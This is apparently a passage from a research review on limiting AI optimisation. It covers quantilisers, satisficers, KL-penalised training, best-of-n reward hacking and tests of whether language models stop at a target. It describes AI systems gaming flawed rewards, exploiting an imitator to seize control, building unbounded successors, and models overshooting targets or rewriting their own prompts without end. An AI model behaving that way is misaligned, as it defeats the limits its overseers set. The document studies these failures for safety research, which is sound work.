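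LessWrong commenters on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* replied that such programs already exist. One mentioned KataGo's early pass and HexHex, a program trained to maximise its chance of winning the board game Hex. Another mentioned Redmond's observation that AlphaGo lost points late in games it was winning. These examples undermine the claim about simplicity, because AlphaGo's slack play came from a plain win/loss reward, while the programmers of SAI and KataGo had to add mechanisms to get larger wins. Stockfish measures its advantage in pawns, so its scoring directly favours keeping them.

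The history of these programs more strongly supports Yudkowsky's argument about commercial pressure. Nobody had to design the programs to play slackly, yet KataGo's and Leela's programmers worked to reduce the slack play, in KataGo's case partly to make the program more useful.

Slack moves are also poor evidence that an AI would leave anything for people. A Go program that gives up four points isn't trying to benefit its opponent, and it might just as easily have kept them. Extra energy can still be useful to an AI in the world even if its goal is bounded, because the AI can use it to run another check. Zen's loss to Park Junghwan showed that a Go program can give away points it needs. When slack comes from such errors, a more accurate system should show less of it.

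One point is 1/361 of a Go board, a share about six million times larger than Earth's share of the sunlight. An AI with even slightly inaccurate estimates might not detect the loss of so little light, but that gives it no reason to leave a gap for Earth. If its simplest design encloses the whole Sun, Earth goes dark unless something in the AI's goal favours leaving a gap.

The commenters also disagreed about whether Stockfish holds on to its pawns. One posted two games, and had captured five pawns in the first and six in the second. Another replied that at the end of the second game Stockfish had two pawns left and its opponent three, so it had hardly given six away. A third objected that capturing pawns is pointless if you then lose, because losing ends whatever else you were trying to achieve. The player who had raised the issue answered that losing to Stockfish does him no harm and he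 can always start another game. People could not start again after losing to an AI that took all the sunlight.

One commenter described how to make Stockfish generous by having it give away a pawn whenever it is ahead by the equivalent of more than 20 pawns and would still be more than 15 ahead afterwards. The commenter thought this would work, but noted that the programmer has to know something about how Stockfish works and that the rule would last only because Stockfish can't robustly improve itself. Unlike a bare threshold, this rule specifies what to do with the surplus, which is to give it to the opponent.

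## Quantilisation: choosing at random among the better ordinary actions

A satisficer might take over a town to guard ten paperclips, because it does not favour ordinary plans over extraordinary ones that also meet its threshold. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantiliser, an agent that favours ordinary plans. It picks at random from the best-rated part of a range of ordinary actions, so it can do better than ordinary behaviour while departing from it only by a limited amount.

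### How a quantiliser chooses

The designers first need a base distribution, a probability distribution over ordinary actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, gives the example of weighting each action by how likely a human is to perform it. The quantiliser ranks these actions by expected utility, the average score it expects from each one under its goal. It then takes actions from the top of the ranking until their base probabilities add up to a fraction *q*, and picks one of them at random in proportion to those probabilities.

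Here is how this might work for the paperclip task, with invented numbers and *q* = 0.1:

| Plan | Base probability | Estimated chance of success | Quantiliser's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make ten and fill a warehouse with counting equipment | 0.001% | 0.99999 | 0.01% |
| Make ten and count them twice | 7.999% | 0.999 | 79.99% |
| Make ten and count them once | 62% | 0.99 | 20% |
| Make ten without counting | 30% | 0.95 | 0% |

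The top two plans make up 8% of the base distribution, so the quantiliser takes the remaining 2% from the third plan. A maximiser would always fill the warehouse, and a satisficer with a threshold of 0.99 could choose any of the top three plans. The quantiliser almost always counts once or twice. If the plans also cover what a person would do afterwards, such as going home, the base distribution specifies how the AI should stop, which a bounded goal does not.

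Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes the two extremes of *q*. With *q* = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As *q* approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser limited to actions the base distribution contains.

### Why the risk is limited

Let *γ*(*a*) be the base probability of action *a*, and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantiliser chooses it. For actions above the cut-off, *Q*(*a*) is *γ*(*a*)/*q*. An action at the cut-off gets whatever probability is left, which can't be more than that, and actions below it get none. So for every action

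$$Q(a)\le\frac{\gamma(a)}{q}$$

Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm an action does, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

The quantiliser's expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. This bound doesn't depend on the agent's utility estimates, so it holds however bad they are, and it holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

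If the base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 has at most a one-in-10,000 chance. For example, if there are a million equally likely actions and one is disastrous, the top 1% contains 10,000 actions. The quantiliser chooses the disastrous one with a probability of 1/10,000 if it is in the top 1%, and never if it isn't. A maximiser would choose it every time if it had the highest rating. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, which is probably safe even if nobody has checked any of the apples.

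According to MIRI, Taylor also shows that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better by the agent's own estimates. This is because the limit has to hold for every possible pattern of harm, including one in which a single action does all the damage, so no action can have more than 1/*q* times its base probability. A quantiliser gives the best-rated actions as much probability as this restriction allows, which maximises the expected score.

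The same argument limits the optimiser's curse. Suppose the agent overrates actions drawn from the base distribution by 0.001 on average, counting underestimates as zero. With *q* = 0.01, it overrates the action it chooses by at most 0.1 on average.

### A won position in Go

Suppose White has a large lead and 200 legal moves. Of these, 160 keep the win and 40 lose a large group and the game. The base distribution, taken from a network trained to predict human moves, gives the 40 losing moves a total probability of 0.1%, shared equally. The program's win rates are saturated, with every move rated above 0.99.

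The table shows how often three programs would play a losing move. The satisficer picks at random, with equal probability, from all moves rated above 0.99, and the quantiliser uses *q* = 0.1.

| Ratings of the losing moves | Maximiser | Satisficer | Quantiliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below all the winning moves | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Pure noise, like the other ratings | 20% | 20% | 0.1% to 0.5% |
| Above all the winning moves | 100% | 20% | 1% |

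The maximiser always plays the highest-rated move, so its safety depends entirely on that move. The satisficer's risk is always 20%, because it accepts all 200 moves and 40 of them lose. The quantiliser's risk never exceeds 1%, because people rarely play the losing moves.

When the ratings are pure noise, the quantiliser's risk stays near 0.1% if the network spreads its probability evenly over the winning moves. If the network instead puts nearly all its probability on one move, about half of the losing moves will rank above that move by chance, and the quantiliser will play those ten times as often as a human would. If all the win rates round to exactly 1, every move is tied. In Turner and Tadepalli's definition, tied actions at the cut-off share the available probability in proportion to the base distribution, so the program would play exactly like the human model.

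A human-like base distribution should also prevent some slack moves. If people put a stone inside their own secure territory once in a thousand moves, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 does so at most once in a hundred. The quantiliser still has no preference for a larger margin, and it will give up points in the ways people commonly do when ahead.

### Where a safe base distribution could come from

The bound is a multiple of the risk in the base distribution, so that risk has to be very small. If ordinary behaviour has a 1% chance of disaster, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 could cause one every time. *Embedded Agency* points out that it is unclear where a trusted distribution would come from, or how designers would estimate its average error.

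One obvious source of ordinary actions is a model trained to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show why this may not be safe. In a situation unlike any in its training data, a good imitator's predictions are uncertain, so it gives some probability to actions people would never take. An agent that uses the imitator as its base can exploit this.

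The theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. One such program imitates people until some new event happens and then pursues the agent's reward. Before the event, this program fits the data as well as one that always imitates people, so the data can't rule it out. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the program is short and gets a meaningful weight. The agent can then pursue almost the maximum reward while staying fairly close to the imitator, however safe the imitated people were. More training data reduces the problem extremely slowly, because simple new events keep happening.

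Cohen and colleagues measure closeness by KL divergence, the average of log(*Q*(*a*)/*γ*(*a*)) over the agent's own actions. A quantiliser instead caps the probability of each action, but the cap has a similar weakness. If an imitator wrongly gives a one-in-a-thousand chance to seizing control in some new situation, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 could seize control one time in ten. Cohen and colleagues suggest using an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain. In theory this avoids the problem, but the ideal version takes too much computation to run, and they did not have the tools to test the proposal.

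### Severe harms and the choice of *q*

A limit on expected harm can still allow a lot of harm. If the base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people, its expected toll is 1,000 deaths. With *q* = 0.01, the bound allows 100,000 expected deaths.

MIRI reports that quantilisers also behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Suppose the unplanned effects of people's ordinary actions do 1,000 units of good and 999 units of harm on average. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 could do up to 9,990 units of harm, without any guarantee of doing more good.

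Carey works out when quantilisation gives the best guarantee. He divides an action's true value into the score given to the agent and a hidden part that the score leaves out. Quantilisation is best when the hidden part can be extremely bad but has an upper limit. If the hidden part has a lower limit but no upper one, either pure imitation or pure maximisation gives the better guarantee. If it has neither limit, only imitation gives any guarantee. For the paperclip task, most of what the score leaves out is damage, so it seems reasonable to assume an upper limit. That assumption seems less reasonable for an AI that runs a large part of the economy, because its unplanned benefits could also be enormous.

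Suppose the hidden part is never positive and costs at most *k* on average under the base distribution. A quantiliser's true value is then at least

$$\text{its expected score}-\frac{k}{q}$$

With *k* = 0.005, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 and an expected score of 0.90 is guaranteed at least 0.85. Lowering *q* to 0.01 might raise the expected score to 0.95 but would reduce the guarantee to 0.45. *Embedded Agency* cautions that lowering *q* can seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning.

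According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), this kind of failure occurs if extreme errors in the measured score become more common relative to extreme values of the true goal. Keeping a smaller top fraction then eventually stops helping and starts to make the true result worse.

This suggests discarding the very highest-rated actions too. A reply in the LessWrong discussion *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* explains that ordinary quantilisers keep these actions because doing so gives the best guaranteed result when the designers know only a limit on the average error. If the designers also know that errors grow especially fast towards the top, discarding the top can be better.

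### A hundred choices in a row

The 1/*q* bound applies to one draw. If an agent makes a separate draw at each of *T* steps, a particular sequence of actions can become up to

$$\left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^T$$

times as likely as under the base distribution. With *q* = 0.1, three steps are enough for a factor of 1,000.

Even *q* = 0.9, which discards only the worst tenth of ordinary moves, can be dangerous. Suppose an attacker in Go needs 50 moves to surround a group, and a human-like player has a 10% chance of defending it after each one. The player would defend at least once in all but about one game in 194. A program that wrongly judges the group safe, as KataGo did with the ring, might rank the defensive moves last. With *q* = 0.9, it would discard exactly those moves every time and never defend.

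Drawing a whole plan at the start solves this problem, because the 1/*q* bound then covers the entire game. With *q* = 0.9, the program would go a whole game without defending in at most about one game in 175. But the agent also gains much less from its estimates. Over 100 moves, a whole-game bound of 100 is equivalent to a factor of about 1.047 per move, the same as discarding the worst 4.5% of moves each time. Ranking complete plans is also impractical in Go, because each plan would need a reply to everything the opponent might do.

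Separate draws are much less dangerous when the harms simply add up. Suppose an AI does 100 unrelated tasks, each with a base risk of one in a million. With *q* = 0.01 for each task, the total risk is at most about 1%, which is 100 times the base total. The larger factor applies when harm depends on a particular combination of actions, such as leaving a group undefended 50 times in a row. The designers may not know in advance which kind of harm they face.

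An agent can also escape the bound by building a maximiser, as Yudkowsky argued a satisficer might. According to MIRI, a quantiliser will avoid this if building a maximiser is very unlikely under its base distribution. But *Embedded Agency* notes that a quantiliser has no special reason to make its successors quantilisers too. The bound limits how often it builds a maximiser to 1/*q* times the base rate, which gives little protection if the base distribution describes people whose job is building AI systems.

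### Tasks that need unusual actions

The cap applies to brilliant actions as well as disastrous ones. AlphaGo gave Lee Sedol's move 78 a probability of one in 10,000. A quantiliser with that estimate as its base and *q* = 0.01 would play the move at most 1% of the time, even if it rated the move far above all others. To play the move every time, it would need a *q* of 1/10,000 or lower, which could raise a base risk of one in a million to one in a hundred.

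Restricting an agent to ordinary actions hardly matters in a won position, because there are many good moves and most of them are ordinary. On a hard task, the same restriction could make the agent useless. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limited optimisation is unlikely to be worthwhile because it reduces an agent's ability to plan and act everywhere, including where there is no danger.

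Taylor's partial answer is "targeted-impact" quantilisation, which would require low impact only within a specified domain. The agent could then work harder elsewhere, but the designers would have to specify the right domain.

### Corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies a version of quantilisation that doesn't need a model of human behaviour. The reward an agent observes can differ from the true reward. For example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum observed reward. If any reward could be wrong in any way, the robot could not tell whether the reward for showering or the reward for baking cakes was wrong, and no strategy would be reliable.

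They therefore assume that only a limited number of states have corrupt rewards, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. They also assume that good states are common, meaning that for any number *δ* between 0 and 1, at most a fraction *δ* of the states have a true reward below *δ*. Even under these assumptions, a reward maximiser can lose almost all of the available reward by settling in a corrupt state. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence of the true reward can do just as badly.

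Their quantilising agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least *δ*, and stays there. At least a fraction 1 − *δ* of the states meet this threshold. If a fraction *ε* of all states are corrupt, the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most *ε*/(1 − *δ*). In the worst case a corrupt state is worth nothing, so the average true reward is at least

$$\delta\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\delta}\right)$$

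The best threshold is 1 − √*ε*, which guarantees a reward of (1 − √*ε*)². If 0.1% of the states are corrupt (*ε* = 0.001), the threshold is about 0.97 and the agent loses at most about 0.06 of the maximum reward per step, whereas a maximiser could lose nearly all of it.

This agent chooses evenly at random from everything above a threshold, so it is also a kind of satisficer. It is safe because the assumptions make corrupt states rare among the good ones, whereas Turner and Tadepalli's theorem concerns cases where most options give power. The assumptions fit a won Go position with a few overrated moves fairly well, but they don't fit the last moments of a ring attack, because the program rates most moves as wins when nearly all of them lose.

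Everitt and colleagues also tested the agent on a grid of 25 squares. One corrupt square showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0. One, two or four good squares were worth 0.9, and the empty squares were worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs. The maximiser is a standard learning algorithm that takes a random action 10% of the time.

| Good squares | Maximiser | *δ* = 0.2 | *δ* = 0.5 | *δ* = 0.8 |
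|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

An even choice between the corrupt square and the good ones would give 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 in the three rows. The results with two and four good squares are close to these values. With only one good square, the agent did much worse, especially at high thresholds, so it evidently wasn't choosing evenly. The grid also violates the assumption that good states are common, so the guarantee does not cover this experiment.

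In most real tasks, an agent can't collect reward by staying in one place, so it has to choose among whole courses of action. Picking at random from the best of these, with equal chances, can fail because thousands of them may be different routes to the same fault, such as a shower that short-circuits a robot's reward sensor. Everitt and colleagues describe a version in which the courses of action collect their rewards in separate sets of states. They consider it impractical to run, and its guarantee is often weak.

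### Setting the limit from data

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding how far an agent may depart from its base distribution. The method starts with a safe policy whose risk is acceptable and a new policy trained to perform better. It caps the new policy's probability for each action at *β* times the safe policy's, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. This limits how much likelier any action can become than under the safe policy, as 1/*q* does for a quantiliser relative to its base distribution.

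The method sets *β* using the safe policy's record, which shows which past actions broke the safety rules. It estimates the new policy's risk by giving more weight to actions that the new policy would take more often. It raises *β* in steps and stops before this estimate, plus an allowance for the next action, exceeds the user's limit. The average risk then stays within that limit, apart from a term that depends on how much *β* would change if one observation were replaced. The guarantee assumes that the kinds of situation the agent meets stay the same. It also covers only the average, so an action in a particular situation can be much riskier.

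In one experiment, a language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem modelled on the design of biological molecules. Without a risk limit, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules. With a fairly loose limit, above 60%, the model broke the rules less often and also found slightly better sequences, probably because it wasted fewer trials.

Those risks are far higher than one in a million, and showing that disasters are rare would require much more data. With a cap of 100 and *n* recorded actions, the allowance for the next action is about 100/*n* by itself. Showing that the risk of disaster is below one in 10,000 would therefore take at least a million recorded actions, even if none of them caused harm.

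## Tests of systems built not to maximise

The case for quantilisers is still mostly mathematical, but programmers have built Go programs, planners and language models that avoid full maximisation in other ways. Most of the experiments show only what weaker optimisation does in general, not what happens once success is almost certain.

### Go programs that aim for an even game

A program that always wins is a poor sparring partner, so programmers have made Go programs that match their opponent's strength. One version of ELF OpenGo searches as usual and discards every move with less than a tenth of the visits of the most-visited one. It then picks at random from the rest, giving move *i* a probability proportional to

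$$N_i^{\,z}$$

where *N* is the number of visits and *z* sets the strength. With *z* = 2 the program usually plays one of its favourite moves. With *z* = 0 all the remaining moves are equally likely, and with a negative *z* it prefers the ones it searched less. Judging by their ratings, the ordinary program should win about 71% of its games against the version with *z* = 2 and more than 99% against the version with *z* = −2.

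After each win the program lowers *z*, and after each loss it raises it, in steps that shrink as it learns about its opponent. In a test against five opponents of fixed strength, it played 100 games against each, and the programmers repeated the whole test five times:

| Opponent's *z* | Wins with *z* fixed at 0 | Wins with adjustment | Average *z* after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6% | 43.4% | 1.93 |
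| 1 | 8.8% | 46.6% | 0.88 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 52.0% | −0.04 |
| −1 | 78.4% | 50.0% | −1.06 |
| −2 | 87.6% | 54.8% | −1.73 |

Another version adjusts *z* during the game, checking its win rate before each move and lowering *z* if the rate is above 50% or raising it if the rate is below. This program gives up some of its chance of winning, whereas a slack move gives up only points. It also provides little evidence about behaviour near certain success, because it weakens its own play long before a win is nearly certain.

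### Search that stays close to human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, wanted programs that play well but still resemble people. They took networks trained to predict human moves and used them to guide a tree search of 50 playouts per move. At each position, the search follows the move with the highest value of

$$Q(a)+c\,\tau(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{N(a)+1}$$

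where *Q* is the move's estimated value, *τ* the probability that a human would play it, *N*(*a*) its visits and *N* the visits to all moves together. A large *c* keeps the program close to the human network, and a small *c* lets it follow its own estimates.

The table shows how often the program's first choice was the move a human had actually played.

| Players | Human network alone | *c* = 5 | *c* = 2 | *c* = 0.5 |
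|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

A little search made the programs much stronger and also more human-like, probably because strong players plan ahead too. In matches of 1,000 games for each setting, some versions beat the human-imitating network without search more than 90% of the time, while still predicting human moves better than it did. So a system can gain a lot from optimisation before it has to depart from ordinary behaviour. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of search, because networks that only imitate strong players are weaker than the players they copy.

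This kind of search approximately maximises the average value of its moves minus a penalty for departing from the human network. The penalty is a KL divergence, like the one Cohen and colleagues use, but in the opposite direction. It averages over the moves a human would play instead of the program's own, so it mainly penalises the program for neglecting human moves. If the program plays one strange move half the time and otherwise follows the human network, the penalty is about 0.69 whether a human would play that move once in 10,000 games or once in a million. A quantiliser would treat the two cases very differently, though a search of 50 playouts would probably never try either move.

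The published results cover whole games and do not report won positions separately. In those positions, the human network should decide most moves because the win rates are nearly equal.

### Why a flatter reward is not enough

In reinforcement learning, a designer might try to stop an agent from collecting too much by making each extra unit worth less. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this works only if the agent has another objective to turn to once it has enough of the first. An agent with a single objective still prefers a little more to no more, so it keeps collecting, just as a Go program with exact win rates would still take the extra point.

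They suggest a score that falls once the agent has passed its target:

$$-\left|\,\omega-\text{total reward}\,\right|$$

Here *ω* is the target. If the target is ten paperclips, making an eleventh lowers the score as much as being one short, so an agent that has eleven has a reason to destroy one. The agent still maximises its expected score, which can't rise above 0. If it isn't sure that it has exactly ten, it gains by counting again. It therefore has no reason to build another factory, but it still has a reason to keep checking. The proposal is supported by an argument but not by an experiment.

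A plan's score also depends on whether the designer applies the formula to each outcome or only to the average. Suppose one plan always makes ten paperclips, while another makes none or twenty with equal probability. Both make ten on average, so both get a perfect 0 if the formula applies to the average. If it applies to each outcome, the second plan scores −10. Vamplew and colleagues recommend scoring each outcome when every attempt matters. The agent must then record its past rewards, because the value of the next unit depends on how many it already has.

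### Plans that aim for an average

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) replaces the goal of maximising with an aspiration, a range of acceptable values for the expected total. The planner is given this range, and all values in it are equally acceptable.

The planner first works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could reach from each state. Suppose it should make ten paperclips on average. One machine can lead to averages from 12 to 20, and another to averages from 0 to 8. Neither range includes ten, so the planner chooses between the machines with equal probability, aiming for 12 with the first and 8 with the second. After each step, it updates its target to keep the same relative position between the lowest and highest expected totals, so a target a quarter of the way up stays a quarter of the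 way up in the next state.

Updating the target solves a problem that a satisficer has when it judges one step at a time. In the earlier 100-step task, each careless step has a 0.9% chance of ruining everything. Suppose the planner aims for a success probability of 0.99 and is careless at the first step. If nothing goes wrong, its target rises to 0.99/0.991, or about 0.999. Another careless step would limit its chance of success to at most 0.991, below the target, so the planner has to be careful at nearly every remaining step, which keeps its overall chance of success at 0.99.

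A target for the average does not control the spread of outcomes, so a plan that makes either none or twenty paperclips would also be acceptable. Dima and colleagues suggest using the agent's remaining freedom to reduce this variation, or to prefer actions that seem safer. One of their safety measures is how unpredictable the agent could make its surroundings from the state it is about to enter. They propose only making safer actions more likely, because minimising any such measure outright would bring back extreme optimisation.

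The planner can meet any achievable aspiration exactly if its model of the world is accurate. The proof also assumes that the world has finitely many states and never returns to an earlier one. Every task therefore ends, so endless checking is ruled out by assumption.

The experiments mainly measured how much computation the planner needed. It needs a set of reference plans whose results surround the target, so Dima and colleagues counted how many plans it tried before finding such a set. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of goals from one to eight, in random worlds with ten steps and two actions per step. With *d* goals, the planner tried fewer than 2*d* + 1 plans on average. They also show one run on a grid of 25 squares in which the planner stayed within its aspiration. These experiments do not test whether the resulting behaviour is safe, or what the planner does when success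 is nearly certain. A planner that aims for exactly 0.99 has no reason to recount its paperclips to reach 0.9999, but it could still recount them without violating its aspiration.

### Picking the best of several answers

Language models allow larger tests of limited optimisation. In best-of-*n* sampling, a model writes *n* answers to the same question, and a second model, the reward model, scores them. The system returns the highest-scoring answer.

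Choosing the best of *n* samples closely resembles quantilisation, with the language model as the base distribution. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the *n* samples, so its probability of being chosen is at most *n* times its probability under the language model. *n* therefore plays the role of 1/*q* in the quantiliser's limit on harm. When both methods are capped at 100 times the model's probability, the quantiliser's choice outranks 99.5% of the model's answers on average, compared with about 99% for the best of 100 samples.

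The answers a reward model scores highest may include many that it overrates. Suppose an answer's true value equals its rank by score, on a scale from 0 to 1, except that the top 5% are worthless. A single answer is then worth 0.45 on average, the best of four 0.62, the best of ten 0.52, and the best of fifty only 0.07. A quantiliser has the same problem, averaging 0.69 with *q* = 0.3, 0.46 with *q* = 0.1, and 0 with *q* = 0.05.

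Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain conditions, the average true value has at most one turning point as *n* grows. If it rises and then falls, it can't rise again, so someone who finds the peak doesn't need to look for a higher one at a larger *n*.

One experiment used 60,000 answers that a small language model, Pythia-1.4B, had written to one prompt. The reward model's scores were made accurate except near the top, where higher scores meant worse answers. Under best-of-*n*, which picks the highest-scoring of *n* answers, the true value rose and then fell as *n* grew. The experiment also tested a softer rule, which picks among the *n* answers at random but favours those with higher scores. When the scores were wrong for only the top 5% of answers, the softer rule, properly tuned, gave a true value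 about 10% higher than best-of-*n* once *n* reached about 50.

In a more realistic test, researchers treated a large reward model as the truth and trained smaller ones to imitate its preferences, sometimes with a quarter of the training labels wrong. The same rise and fall appeared in some runs. In others, the small model's scores were so misleading that the best policy was not to select at all. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an earlier experiment by Dubois and colleagues, also with a quarter of the labels wrong, in which results got worse beyond 16 answers. People who compare answers disagree with one another about a quarter of the time.

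To find the peak, Khalaf and colleagues need true scores for a sample of answers. People or a more compute-intensive reward model could score ordinary quality, but a sample will seldom contain a one-in-a-million disaster. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead makes the reward estimates more pessimistic, without retraining the reward model. It also reports earlier work in which combining several reward models reduced over-optimisation but did not end it.

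All these experiments vary how hard a system optimises a flawed score. None of them gives the system a task it could finish, so the results cannot show whether a system would stop.

### Penalties for leaving the reference model

Developers also train language models directly on a reward model's scores, usually with a penalty for departing from a reference model, the version before this training. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that without a penalty, maximising the reward makes the model collapse onto a narrow set of outputs. With one, the best possible result is

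$$\pi(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{U(a)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where *π*₀ is the reference model, *U* the reward, *β* the strength of the penalty, and *Z* a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and Perez interpret this as Bayesian updating, in which the reference model is the prior belief and the reward is the evidence.

If the reward is a probability of success, it lies between 0 and 1, so *Z* is at least 1 and no action can become more than *e*^(1/*β*) times as likely as under the reference model. A bounded reward combined with a penalty therefore gives a cap like a quantiliser's. With *β* = 0.2, the cap is about 148.

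In theory, this combination also removes most of the incentive for endless checking. In the earlier paperclip example, a maximiser would always fill a warehouse with counting equipment, while a person would do so with probability 0.001%. With *β* = 0.1, the penalised agent would do so with probability 0.0012%, because the small gain in the probability of success barely changes the exponential. This calculation assumes that training finds the best policy and that the reference model gives extreme plans a suitably low probability.

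Rewards without a maximum are riskier. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the reward into true value and error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are relatively common, the KL penalty can fail completely. Suppose the reference model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing an answer that the reward model overrates by a million points. Raising that chance to one in 100,000 adds 10 points to the average reward but only about 0.00015 to the KL divergence. Nearly all the other answers stay the same, so the model scores far better without being any more useful.

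The penalty for diverging from the reference model works when errors are smaller, light-tailed and unrelated to true value. True value can then grow without limit as developers relax the penalty. Kwa and colleagues get similar results for an agent that picks at random among answers scoring above a threshold, as some satisficers do. If errors are heavy-tailed, raising the threshold eventually brings average true value back to that of the reference model.

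Capping the reward for each answer prevents this failure, but capping the average reward does not. Once the average is close to its cap, the model gains more by reducing the penalty than by earning extra reward. It can keep the average high and the penalty low by keeping a few wildly overrated answers and otherwise copying the reference model. As with the plan that makes either no paperclips or twenty, a score based on the average does not reflect what happens in individual cases.

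Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores given by two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with each model, and 16,000 strings written by a chat model with one of them. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, although one of those for random text was ambiguous. They then searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 points, and would have greatly increased KL divergence because the string was so unlikely. These reward models therefore seem safe from this particular failure, though the positive result requires errors that are independent of true value, and theirs probably are not.

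Cohen and colleagues did find a different weakness when they tested their theory that an agent can exploit an imitator's uncertainty. They trained a language model with a penalty for departing from Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that predicts text. Mixtral gave simple behaviours some probability, and the trained model exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. Like the best-of-*n* experiments, this one tests how well a limit on optimisation holds, not what happens after a task is almost complete.

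### Do language models stop at a target?

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) reports the most direct test of stopping. Two small language models released in 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, had to keep a number near a target, as a body keeps its temperature steady. At each of 100 steps, the number changed at random by between −5 and +3. The model could then add to it or leave it alone, but not reduce it. The model earned one point for every unit it added. If the number was more than 10 away from the target, the model lost ten points for each unit of the difference.

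When there was only one number to manage, each model succeeded in most of its ten runs. Both added units when the number was low and did nothing when it was high, even though adding more always brought some reward. None of the few failures involved runaway growth.

When given two independent numbers to control, both models sometimes pushed one number far beyond its target, often after a good start. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both numbers close to their targets for about 40 steps. It then began adding to the second number at almost every step and finished 227 above the target. In another run, the amounts it added kept growing, usually by five each time, and it finished almost 11,000 above the target.

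Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to a runaway maximiser, but the rewards in the second run don't fit that comparison well. Near the end, the model earned 325 points for the units it added in one step and lost about 110,000 for being so far above the target. An agent that maximised its total reward would have stopped adding units long before. They also suggest that the failures come from the model copying patterns in its own earlier answers, which fits the regular steps of five.

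Another test involved diminishing returns. The models divided ten units per step between two goals, and each extra unit was worth less the more a goal already had. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all ten units to the first goal from step 11 onwards. By the last step, those ten units earned 0.9 points but would have earned 6.3 if given to the second goal, even before counting the penalty for imbalance. Adding a hint about balance to the instructions helped but did not prevent such failures.

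These results come from two outdated models, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose do not report how often each failure occurred. The models' success with a single number still shows that a language model can stop at a bounded target when its instructions and rewards are clear. But the models could read the number exactly, so the test left out the small remaining doubt that would give a success-probability maximiser a reason to keep checking.

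In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) studied a task with no fixed end. Six language models each repeatedly rewrote their own system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. After testing each draft, a model could adopt it, write another or declare that no further change was needed. Each model completed nine runs, normally limited to 20 rounds each.

Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose to stop in all of their runs, and Opus usually did so within three rounds. GPT-4o stopped in only one of its nine runs. Stroganov let another GPT-4o run continue past the limit, and the model was still adding material after 101 rounds. Grok-4 tended to stop when it had no assigned goal or when its goal was its own happiness, but not when it was told to create a better version of itself.

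The models decided for themselves what counted as good enough, so they had neither a bounded target nor a probability of success to raise. GPT-4o was told to improve without limit, so its task was never finished and its long run only superficially resembles endless checking. The differences between models given the same instructions suggest that training strongly affects when a model stops, even if its stated goal doesn't specify a stopping point.
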